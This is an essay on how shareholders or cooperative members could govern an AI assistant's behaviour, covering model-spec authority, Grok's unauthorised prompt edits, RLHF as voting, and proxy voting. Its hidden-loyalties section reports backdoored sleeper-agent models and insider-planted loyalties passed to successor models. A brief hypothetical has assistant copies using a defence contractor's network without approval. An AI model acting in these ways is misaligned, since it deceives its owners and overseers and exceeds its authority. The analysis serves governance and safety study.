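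Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, which from highest to lowest is root, system, developer, user or guideline. Developers and users cannot override root or system rules. Overriding a user-level principle, such as truthfulness, takes an explicit instruction, but a hint is enough to override a guideline on a matter such as tone. If a user asks the model to insult them for fun, it should generally do so despite the default against abuse, but it should not help them build a bomb. The cooperative's power over answers about doses would therefore depend on the level OpenAI had given the relevant rule.

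Mowshowitz says the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec leaves the chain of command basically unchanged, and the document remains the only source of root-level instructions. A message that claims to come from OpenAI's chief executive therefore cannot create a root rule; someone has to edit the document. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses the February 2025 version, Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI had put all the other rules inside the chain of command, so whoever is at the top level can change them.

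Neither company gives shareholders or members a rank of their own. A shareholder who types a question into ChatGPT has the same authority as any other user. If the cooperative builds its assistant on Claude or GPT, the cooperative is the operator or developer and its members are users. A rule in the standing instructions would normally override a member's request, even if most other members agreed with the request.

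Leaving shareholders out is consistent with company law, since they usually cannot give orders to staff either. It is less satisfactory for matters reserved for a vote of the owners. If members properly adopted a bylaw on how their assistant handles personal records, the bylaw would still reach the model only as operator instructions, with no more authority than a line an employee added on a whim.

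OpenAI also keeps shareholders' financial interests out of the model's aims. The Model Spec commits the company to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. The company also does not want its models to pursue its mission of benefiting humanity on their own initiative, because they would then decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society. So OpenAI's directors can have duties to shareholders and to a public benefit without the model having either as a goal.

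### What a model can know about authorisation

A rule that gives official processes the final say is useful only if the model can detect when those processes are being followed. During a conversation, the software marks which text came from the operator and which from the user. The model cannot observe who typed it, whether that person had permission, or what happened at the board meeting. It has even less information during training, which adjusts its weights whether or not anyone approved the change.

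The board could digitally sign each approved instruction with a secret cryptographic key, and software could check the signature before passing the instruction to the model. A signature is better evidence than board minutes, which anyone can forge. It would prove that somebody used the board's key, which is good evidence that the board approved the instruction as long as nobody has stolen the key, though the members may still disagree with the board.

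Both companies have written rules for cases where the model has reason to doubt who is instructing, controlling or overseeing it. Under the constitution, Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive, without fighting back or trying to escape. Mowshowitz reports that, under a new section of the October Model Spec, GPT should support correction and shutdown and flag any evidence of compromised oversight.

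These rules make sense in flagrant cases, but a model cannot require proof for every instruction. If it stopped work whenever an instruction was in doubt, any user could disable it by claiming that the directors had been dismissed. The model could also hardly distinguish a change to the answers about doses that the board had voted for from one that an engineer had made alone.

A model also should not decide for itself what the owners want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns GPT not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made, and applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI. Suppose the cooperative's assistant read hundreds of complaints about refusals and concluded that most members would vote to end the refusals. Under OpenAI's approach, it could tell the staff, but it should not act as though the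 vote had taken place.

### The changes to Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its standing instructions were to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval. The company reversed it.

A more serious case followed on May 14, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. According to the company, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke internal policies, and the person who made it had bypassed the existing review of such changes. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's instructions,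 stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the underlying language model, not the model itself. The update was live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI did not call this update unauthorised, so normal permission to change the software was apparently enough to produce behaviour that the company says it never wanted.

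For a few hours in May, the person who could edit the instructions had more practical control over Grok's answers on that topic than xAI's investors, directors or written policies. But the company noticed and restored the old instructions, so its management had lasting control. Shareholders had no apparent part in either change.

The public also noticed the change in May quickly because the answers were so strange. An unauthorised edit that made an assistant slightly more likely to discuss high doses, or slightly more favourable about one company's products, could go unnoticed for much longer. Publishing the instructions, as xAI promised to do, would help people detect such edits if the published text matches the text in use.

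### Hidden loyalties

Anyone who can open the file can read a model's standing instructions, but loyalties trained into the weights are much harder to find. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a few insiders, or a single executive, might train a model to advance their interests while it appears to follow its behaviour document. If companies then use that model to help build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.

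This would undermine the shareholders' power to replace the directors. New directors would inherit the old model. Even if they ordered it to serve the company, it could behave well in every test while still favouring their predecessors.

No widely used model is publicly known to have a loyalty of this kind, but experiments suggest that such a loyalty could survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through several standard methods of safety training. The researchers installed it deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence of how likely anyone else is to do so.

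An auditor's ability to find a hidden loyalty in a model may depend on access to its weights and training data. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had this access, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, as a customer would, and failed. The study covered a single model with an aim the researchers had planted, but the result is discouraging for an owner who has no more access than the public.

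Most proposed checks are meant to prevent any one person from changing a model alone. A company can require two people to approve each training run, and record data and code in logs that its own staff cannot alter. It can also give independent auditors, including ones the owners commission, access to the weights. Anthropic's constitution also directs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. That could stop an insider who only asks Claude for help, but it is a weak defence against one who can retrain the model, since retraining might remove the refusal.

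### Algorithmic corporations

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes new legal entities and works in the opposite direction, tracing an AI system's acts back to an owner. In its hypothetical example, an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and the copies consult models from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and nobody can establish which system approved it.

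The proposed remedy is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owners would have to be identifiable humans, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land.

The owner would give an AI manager a secret cryptographic key that lets it act for the A-corp. The manager could then issue limited permissions to other systems. For example, one copy of the assistant might be allowed to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might be allowed to spend up to $100. Each act would carry a digital signature, so investigators could trace it through the permission and the key to the A-corp and its owner. The law would treat any act under those credentials as the A-corp's own, even if one of its systems had exceeded its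 authority.

This works best with one owner, because there is somebody to sue and that person has a reason to supervise the system. The public record is still possible with many owners, since companies already keep registers of thousands of shareholders. It would be harder to keep for shares that change hands every day, often through brokers who hold them for somebody else.

Members would have almost no incentive to supervise, though. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally risk only the value of their stakes. If 40,000 members each put $50 into an A-corp, it would have $2 million to pay for any harm, but no member would lose more than $50. Few people would read technical logs to protect $50. Existing law can make owners pay more in some cases, and Arbel and colleagues would hold them responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted, but a member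 with one vote in 40,000 could seldom have averted it.

The proposal insists on human ownership, but Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to generally match those of its senior AI managers. They argue that these managers will guard the A-corp's money and computing power, because they need both to achieve their goals, and that badly organised A-corps will run out of resources. This might produce A-corps that respond to fines and lawsuits, but it doesn't ensure that an A-corp will do what its owners would have chosen.

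In an ordinary company, one can trace authority from the shareholders to the directors they elected and then to the people those directors hired. In an A-corp, authority comes from holding the key. When there are 40,000 owners, somebody has to hand over the key for them, and whoever does so has the most important control right.

The owners could divide that power. Existing software can require several people's signatures for one action, so a cooperative might elect nine trustees and require five of them to approve a new AI manager or a change to the manager's standing instructions. If xAI had used a system that rejected instructions without the required signatures, one employee alone probably could not have made the change to Grok in May 2025. The cooperative's members could also check afterwards which trustees had signed. They would still need a way to tell the trustees what they wanted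 and to test whether the model did it.

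## Combining many owners' wishes into one target

Owners who can instruct their trustees still have to agree on the instructions. Agreement is easier in some companies because shareholders with very different tastes can all want the same thing.

### When shareholders have nothing to settle

Shareholders with different needs can still agree on which investments a company should make, as Irving Fisher explained in *The Theory of Interest* (1930). Suppose a company can either pay its shareholders $100 now or spend the money on a project that will pay them $121 in a year, and anyone can borrow or lend at 10 per cent. One shareholder is saving for retirement and another needs cash this month. The saver prefers the project because lending out $100 would bring only $110. The shareholder who needs cash prefers it too, because she can borrow $110 today and repay the loan with the $121. The managers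 can therefore approve the project without knowing anything about either shareholder. Economists call this result Fisher separation, because the company's investment decisions are separate from its owners' preferences about when to spend.

If Fisher separation held for an AI company, the company would not need to ask its shareholders about medicine doses. It would pick the rule that made it most valuable, and shareholders who disliked the rule could spend their extra money on whatever they cared about.

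The conditions are strict. Owners must be able to borrow and lend on the same terms, and to insure against or bet on any future event that affects the company. The company must be too small to influence prices, and its owners must care about it only for the money it brings them. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of a General Motors shareholder who also buys cars and may prefer low prices to high profits. Every member of the cooperative is in this position, because the members are the people who use its AI assistant.

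### Harms that owners cannot undo

Hart and Zingales focus mainly on owners who care about harm to other people. Friedman's view that companies should leave good causes to their shareholders works for charity, since a shareholder can give away a dollar as easily as the company can. His view works badly when the same act produces both the profit and the harm. For example, Walmart sold high-capacity gun magazines. A shareholder worried about mass shootings might achieve less by donating her dividends to gun control than Walmart would by not selling the magazines. Similarly, if an AI system's answer leads to an overdose, a shareholder in the company cannot undo the harm by donating her dividends.

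In their model, a company chooses between a dirty technology and a clean one. In one example the dirty technology earns $150 and causes $60 of pollution, while the clean one earns $100 and causes none. Each shareholder *i* gives the harm a weight λ(*i*) between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean technology if

100 > 150 − 60λ(*i*),

which means that λ(*i*) must be more than 5/6. The size of the holding makes no difference, because Hart and Zingales assume that shareholders feel responsible for harm in proportion to their stakes.

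In a majority vote, the median shareholder's λ determines the outcome. Suppose shareholders with a λ of 0.8 hold 51 per cent of the votes and shareholders with a λ of 1 hold the rest. The company will pollute because the median λ of 0.8 is below 5/6, even though the average is about 0.9.

A vote still protects such owners better than the stock market does. If the company is clean and worth $100, a bidder who plans to make it dirty might offer $120. Each small shareholder knows that her decision will almost certainly not settle the outcome, so she sells, even if she would have voted against the plan. Nobody has a financial reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, since the buyer would pay $150 for a company that would then be worth $100. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift", though they think American takeover law and companies' defences have weakened it. They want shareholders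 to vote on broad policy questions.

This depends on shareholders voting as if their own vote will decide the result, which is a doubtful assumption for someone with one vote in 40,000. There is some evidence, though, that owners want more than money. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) points to a sharp rise in shareholder campaigns on environmental and social issues, some of which may lower the company's market value.

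They also concede in the earlier paper that if shareholders' social views differ enough, voting may combine them so badly that maximising market value is the better goal. They know of no evidence that market value is the better goal, but opinions about how a chatbot should behave differ a great deal, so the concession may apply there.

### Why large groups of owners tend to be alike

Hansmann identifies two problems with owners deciding together. First, they spend time learning about the issues, arguing and building coalitions. Second, they may make a bad decision. The vote may follow the median owner's preference when another choice would do more good on average, or the best-informed owners or the people who set the agenda may get their way. Both problems tend to get worse as owners' interests diverge.

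His evidence comes from the kinds of firms that survive. Two or three owners often have quite different interests, as when one partner puts up the money and the other runs the business, but they can negotiate. In larger groups, owners nearly always have similar stakes. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risk. Leading law firms once commonly divided profits among partners strictly by age, which gave them no financial reason to work harder but avoided arguments over who deserved more. Hansmann (1998), in *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, similarly concludes that employee ownership does relatively well when the employees in control have very similar interests.

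Hansmann admits that this is casual observation, and that he cannot tell whether the arguing or the bad decisions did more harm. But the pattern is discouraging for a general-purpose AI system, because its owners have to decide about medicines, politics, privacy and children's homework, not just a single product like wheat. A cooperative of pharmacists only would probably agree on a rule about doses quite easily.

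### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose the cooperative's members divide into three equal blocs over how the assistant should handle questions about high doses. The cautious bloc's first choice is a refusal, followed by an answer with a warning, then a straight answer. The moderate bloc prefers an answer with a warning, then a straight answer, then a refusal. The third bloc prefers a straight answer but thinks warnings give false comfort, so its second choice is a refusal.

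Two of the three blocs prefer a refusal to a warning, two prefer a warning to a straight answer, and two prefer a straight answer to a refusal. Whatever the assistant does, a two-thirds majority would rather it did something else. If the chair holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third, the chair can get any of the three results by choosing which two options go first.

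Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings can do all of the following: accept any set of rankings, always produce a consistent group ranking, put A above B whenever everyone does, compare A with B using only people's views of A and B, and avoid giving one person's ranking the final say every time. Groups can still make decisions using a method that lacks at least one of these properties.

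The best-known way around this problem is the median voter result, which Duncan Black published in 1948. It applies when the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose 15,000 members want no discussion of doses above the label, 10,000 would allow discussion of up to twice the labelled dose, and 15,000 want no limit. The middle option then beats either extreme by 25,000 votes to 15,000. The bloc that dislikes warnings broke the condition on preferences by ranking the middle option last. The result also usually fails when people vote on a package of several issues at once.

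Members could vote on each issue separately, but the results can contradict each other. In the table, three equal blocs, each with consistent views, consider a request.

| | Is this request dangerous? | Should the assistant refuse dangerous requests? | Should it refuse this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

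The majority holds that the request is dangerous and that the assistant should refuse dangerous requests, yet also that it should answer this one. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any method that treats all members alike and settles every question by the same rule will sometimes give contradictory answers or leave a question open, even when each member's views are consistent.

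The assistant refuses if the cooperative votes only on the first two questions, and answers if it votes only on the last. Somebody has to choose between these procedures. The problem is a practical one for behaviour documents, which contain both general rules and worked examples. If the members voted on the rules and a panel of members graded the examples, training could push the model towards both refusing and answering.

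### Counting heads or shares

The result also depends on how much each owner's vote counts. Suppose 40,000 people own a million shares in an AI company: 30,000 own 10 shares each and 10,000 own 70 each. A proposal that the AI refuse fewer requests has the support of 80 per cent of the small holders and 30 per cent of the large ones. It wins with 27,000 votes, or 67.5 per cent, if each owner has one vote, but loses with 45 per cent if each share has one vote. These figures assume that every owner votes, which seldom happens when ownership is dispersed.

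Unequal votes can remove contradictions. If Bloc 2 in the table held 51 per cent of the votes, the company's policy would be consistent, but it would simply be Bloc 2's view that the request is dangerous and the assistant should answer it.

When developers train on people's ratings, they usually give equal weight to each comparison rather than to each person or each share. An owner who rated 500 pairs of answers would count 500 times as much as an owner who rated one, unless the engineers corrected for it.

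### Training as an election

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people pick the better of two answers, and engineers fit a scoring model to these choices to guide the training. The scoring model's input normally doesn't include who made each choice, so the model treats the raters as one slightly inconsistent person.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers coming up equally often, the scoring model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count here is its average share of wins against the other answers.

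Suppose 60 of 100 members rank a straight answer first, a warning second and a refusal third. The other 40 rank a warning first, a refusal second and a straight answer third. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each answer wins.

| | Against straight | Against warning | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight answer | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Answer with warning | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
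| Refusal | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

The assistant would learn to give warnings, although 60 per cent of members prefer a straight answer to either alternative. If the staff had never shown anyone a refusal, the straight answer would have won 60 to 40. The people who choose which answers the raters see can therefore change the outcome without altering any ratings.

Raters can manipulate the result too. If the 60 members pretend to like warnings least, the average for warnings falls to 40 and the straight answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters may have a reason to misreport this way. Owners who will use the assistant probably have a stronger reason than hired raters who never will.

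Another problem is that a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a college admissions chatbot asks its users whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but hurts the poorer students a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also point out that ignoring strong preferences is sometimes good, since catering to the people with the most extreme ones can be dangerous.

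One proposed improvement is for the scoring model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. This was tested on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels to distinguish the two. In one version, the answers explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but 0.53 in the two combined. A board could use this kind of signal to identify the questions that divide the owners and put those to a vote.

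### How much the owners can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could give its users to the average benefit from the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average benefit, and a distortion of 2 means it could achieve as little as half of that.

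They assume that people are more likely to pick the better of two answers when the difference matters more to them. A number β sets how reliable their choices are. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

at least when there are many possible answers. This is about 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when β is 5, and about 5 when β is 10.

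The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. With β = 5, for example, 990 of the 40,000 members might get a benefit of 1 from one answer and nothing from any other, while everybody else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from that one. The 990 choose their answer 99 per cent of the time. The rest choose against it only 51 per cent of the time because they hardly care, but there are so many of them that every comparison comes out at about 50–50. The ratings then don't distinguish the minority's answer from the others, even though its average benefit would be about two and a half times that of any other.

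Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse. At β = 5, Gölz and colleagues can guarantee only that its distortion stays below about 6.4. In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original, and the worst-case distortion then grows exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare two usable answers with a third that the original model hardly ever gives. The scores are then accurate for the rare answer but misleading for the two usable ones.

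Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. With the 60 and 40 members above, it would always give the straight answer. With the three blocs whose majority preferences form a cycle, it would refuse, warn and answer straight a third of the time each. That is fair to the blocs, but a member who asks the same question twice could get different responses, which a board might struggle to explain.

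These are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller. The calculation also puts everyone's benefits on one scale, which assumes that we can compare a nurse's frustration with a parent's worry. But it shows that collecting more ratings of this kind will not solve the problem. Asking each owner several questions and recording who gave which answers would help more.

### Two attempts to ask the public

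Developers have also asked people directly what the rules should be. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, although the organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or unusable, which left 275.

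The software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers used that cut-off only because they wanted the public's constitution to contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

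About half of the concepts and values in the two documents overlapped, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one small model on each document. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. But the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and on contentious topics it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model might refuse.

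*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because the smaller group could block a statement that the larger one liked. The bigger weakness is that the constitution left out the blocked statements, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Much of the disagreement about medicine doses is of this kind, and a model still has to respond in some way when somebody asks about them.

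The staff also kept a lot of discretion. Early versions of the models were so cautious that they could respond to "hey" by apologizing for their previous answers, until the researchers gave the harmlessness data less weight. Anthropic says it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, since some of the public's rules may not have been relevant to any of those prompts.

OpenAI asked people to judge example answers and derived rules from their judgments. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers per prompt, for 5 to 20 prompts each. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

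Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, but OpenAI decided what to do with them. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the most authority. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

Both exercises polled members of the public, not owners. A company could put the same questions to a sample of its shareholders, but it would have to decide whether to sample people or shares. It would still need a rule for the contested statements.

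### Settings, bargains and fixed purposes

The cooperative could avoid many of these problems by setting a minimum that applies to everybody and letting each member adjust the rest, instead of choosing a single policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give a simple example of the advantage in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. If half of the users value only one answer and half value only another, any single policy gives an average benefit of ½, while a policy that gives each half its favourite gives 1. Their training method does this for many groups at once, even when they overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method, compared with 1.28 with Nash learning.

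The method requires data on which groups a user belongs to, and a larger pool of ratings when groups are small. If the groups do not predict what people want, the method does not improve the worst case. Coffee is also an easy case because one person's cup does not hurt anyone else, whereas a member may ask about a dose for a child. Members would therefore still have to agree on the minimum. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several default settings that reflect different values, and these would also need common limits.

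The owners could also bargain. In the standard theory, which John Nash published in 1950, each side's gain is how much better it does than if talks had failed, and the fair agreement maximizes the product of the gains. This protects people from agreements that leave them with almost nothing, but it gives great power to whoever sets the fallback. If the assistant will keep refusing when talks fail, the members who want refusals have no reason to agree to anything else. Hansmann's evidence also suggests that negotiation works among two or three owners but breaks down in larger groups.

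Software agents might negotiate for thousands of members more cheaply than the members could. Researchers call this a delegation game, in which each principal has an agent and the agents' combined actions affect everyone. The principals can lose because the agents fail to cooperate, because an agent's goals differ from its principal's, or because the deal gives some principals far too much weight. Even if every agent has exactly its principal's goals and all the agents cooperate perfectly, the only guarantee is that no principal could do better without another doing worse. A deal that gives the nurses everything and the worried parents nothing could meet that condition.

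Finally, the founders could write a purpose into the charter and leave the owners nothing to decide. Hart and Zingales are sceptical, because founders cannot foresee the decisions that will come up and courts rarely punish directors for straying from a vague mission. A founder can instead choose directors who share the purpose and let them pick their successors. Hart and Zingales think this works well in charitable foundations, where the decisions are mostly about who gets the money, but less well in companies, because it also protects incompetent managers. A fixed purpose such as "promote health" would not settle the dispute over doses either, since both sides believe they are promoting it.

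Individual settings above a shared minimum look like the best of these options for the cooperative, because they leave the fewest questions to decide collectively. The owners would still need to vote on the minimum, and with three or more possible minimums, the people who write the ballot would have some influence over which one wins.

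## Shareholder voting: who votes, and who votes for them

When 40,000 people vote on one rule, each of them has very little reason to take part. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out the standard account of this problem in 1968. They were writing about political elections, but the reasoning also applies to companies and cooperatives. A person votes if

pB + D > C.

Here p is the chance that her vote changes the result, and B is how much she gains if her side wins. C is the burden of voting, including the time it takes to understand the question. D is whatever she gets from voting regardless of the result, such as the satisfaction of doing her duty.

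Suppose all 40,000 of the cooperative's members vote on the assistant's minimum rule for medicines, and each is equally likely to vote either way. The chance that one vote decides the result is about √(2 / (π × 40,000)), or 0.4 per cent. If winning is worth $50 to a member, the expected benefit of voting, pB, is only 20 cents, which is hardly worth the time it takes to read the ballot. If each member instead has a 52 per cent chance of supporting the rule, the chance of deciding the vote drops to about one in 20,000 trillion.

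Nobody knows the split that precisely, so the last figure is too pessimistic. A member who thinks support is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent has about one chance in 4,000 of deciding the vote, which makes pB just over a cent. If she cares about the other members and values the right result at $1 for each of the 40,000, B is $40,000 and pB rises to about $10. But she would first have to find out which result is better for them, which is most of the cost of voting.

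### Which small shareholders vote

In a company, a larger stake raises both p and B. To see whether shareholders respond to this, Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2021), in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process*, studied American retail shareholders, who invest for their own accounts. They used data on 17,937 meetings between 2015 and 2017 from Broadridge, which handles voting for most American brokers. Only 7 million of the 46 million accounts voted even once in those three years.

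On average, 11 per cent of a company's retail accounts voted, but those accounts held 32 per cent of the retail shares, because larger holders were more likely to vote. Turnout rose from 2.7 per cent among accounts with less than a billionth of a company to 9.1 per cent among those with between a ten-millionth and a millionth. The median account held about 0.13 millionths of a company. In a company worth $10 billion, that is $1,300 of shares, and a decision that made the company 1 per cent more valuable would earn the holder $13. Turnout was also higher when more money was at stake, such as when a company was doing badly or proposing a merger.

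Brav and colleagues found that some small shareholders voted even at companies where a single institution owned more than half the shares, so their votes could not affect the result. For these shareholders, D must exceed C.

Turnout also depends heavily on how easy it is to vote. Some companies stopped posting full voting papers to shareholders who had not chosen a delivery method and sent them a one-page notice instead, which made it harder to vote by post or telephone. Turnout fell by 45 percentage points among those who had voted that way the year before, while those who had voted online kept voting as before.

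Retail shareholders who vote differ from those who don't. At annual meetings, 58 per cent of the retail accounts that voted backed management on every item, and those accounts held 76 per cent of the retail shares voted. Small retail holders supported environmental and social proposals more often than institutions did, while large ones supported them less often. People who seldom voted were much more favourable to sharehol ​der proposals than regular voters were. Low turnout therefore makes retail shareholders look more content with management than they probably are.

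Together, retail shareholders can still change results. If none of them had voted in those three years, 122 proposals that passed would have failed and 39 that failed would have passed, not counting director elections and routine matters. Removing the votes of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest managers of index funds, would have had a similar effect.

Participation has since fallen. According to Broadridge's *ProxyPulse*, retail shareholders voted 28.0 per cent of their shares in 2025, the lowest in nine years, and institutions voted 76.6 per cent, down from 83.0 per cent in 2021. Retail shareholders owned 29 per cent of the shares, so at these rates they cast only about 13 per cent of the votes. Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* (2026) gives an average quorum of 84 per cent but does not separate retail shareholders from institutions.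 A quorum also includes shares that brokers vote on routine matters without instructions from the owner, so it overstates owners' participation.

### From a saver to the tally

A saver might own shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, both through a broker and through her retirement savings in an index fund, which holds shares in every company in a stock market index.

The shares at the broker are in "street name", which means that the broker or another custodian holds them for her, together with those of other customers. Brav and colleagues cite an estimate that 75 to 80 per cent of shares in American public companies are held this way. Before the annual meeting she gets an email with a link to a voting website, often separate from the broker's own, where she chooses for or against on each item. The broker receives her choices as instructions and casts the votes that go into the company's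 count. In this process, called proxy voting, she authorises somebody else to cast her votes at a meeting she does not attend.

If she ignores the email, the broker may vote her shares on routine items such as the choice of auditor, but not on directors or shareholders' proposals. Unlike an institution, she cannot leave her broker a general instruction such as "support more disclosure about AI", so she has to decide each item at every company every year.

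The saver has even less say over the shares in the index fund, because the fund is the shareholder and she owns a piece of the fund. The manager's stewardship team talks to companies and decides how to vote, and she may never learn that Alphabet held a vote. The team may consult a proxy adviser, a firm that researches ballots and recommends votes. The two main ones are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. If her savings are in a workplace pension, she is a step further from the vote, because an employer or trustee picked the fund manager.

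Neither route lets her express a preference on a matter that is not on the ballot. If she wants Google's Gemini models to refuse fewer medical questions, she, the broker and the fund have nothing to vote on.

### Why index funds spend little on voting

Suppose an index fund holds $1 billion of shares in a company and charges savers 0.05 per cent a year. If the fund's stewardship team raises the company's value by 1 per cent, the savers gain $10 million, but the manager's annual fees rise by only $5,000. Rival index funds that own the same company get the same percentage gain without doing any of the work. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in 2019 that index fund managers therefore spend too little on monitoring and defer too much to directors.

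Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock disagree, arguing that the largest managers hold so much stock that even a tiny fraction of the gain pays for some staff, and that what the staff learn about one company helps them vote at hundreds of others. This is a fair reply where a vote affects share prices. It is much weaker when the issue is how a model answers questions, which may matter to savers without moving the share price. The manager would then earn nothing by finding out what the savers want.

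Managers also have political reasons for caution. Vanguard paid $29.5 million to settle a case that Texas and ten other states brought over how it applied climate policies to coal companies. *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026) reports that Vanguard agreed not to press companies to take specific actions such as cutting emissions. Under new regulatory guidance in 2025, a large fund that presses management on a subject might also have to file as an investor seeking influence over the company. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have each split their stewardship staff into two teams that vote separately, though the two teams often vote the same way.

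Such pressures have affected how institutions vote. Between 2021 and 2025, their support for environmental and social proposals fell from 40.4 to 14.8 per cent of the shares they voted, according to Broadridge, while retail shareholders' support fell only from 17.9 to 15.8 per cent. The proposals changed over those years, and more of them came from conservative groups, but both kinds of shareholder were voting on the same ballots. It seems unlikely that savers whose fund managers vote for them had changed their minds so much more than savers who vote their own shares.

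### Giving savers a say

Some fund managers now offer pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors choose how the fund votes their portion of its shares. The number of funds offering this choice through Broadridge rose from 8 in the year to June 2023 to 374 in the year to June 2025, and Broadridge expected more than 400 in 2026. Crozier and colleagues, who advise companies on shareholder votes, report that most investors either do not sign up or choose to follow the manager's stewardship team anyway. In their experience, the programmes have made no meaningful difference to how the three largest managers vote.

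The formula helps explain this. Pass-through voting lowers C, because an investor typically picks a ready-made policy once and need not study each ballot. But p is still close to zero. Ready-made policies are also too general to express specific preferences. An investor may be able to choose one that favours more disclosure or one that follows the board, but she cannot use it to ask for a report on chatbots and not one on water.

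Some people want to go further and require index funds to vote all their shares in proportion to the instructions they receive. If 1 per cent of a fund's investors sent instructions, each of them would in effect vote on behalf of a hundred investors. That would take power from the manager but give it to a small and probably unusual minority.

In 2025 ExxonMobil began letting its retail shareholders sign a standing instruction to vote with the board at every future meeting, either on everything or on everything except mergers and contested director elections. They still receive the voting papers and can override or cancel the instruction at any time. *2026 Proxy Season* (Ahmadi, 2026) reports the company's statement that about 75 per cent of its retail-held shares went unvoted at its 2025 meeting. By June 2026 only one other public company, BigBear.ai, offered such a programme, according to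 Crozier and colleagues.

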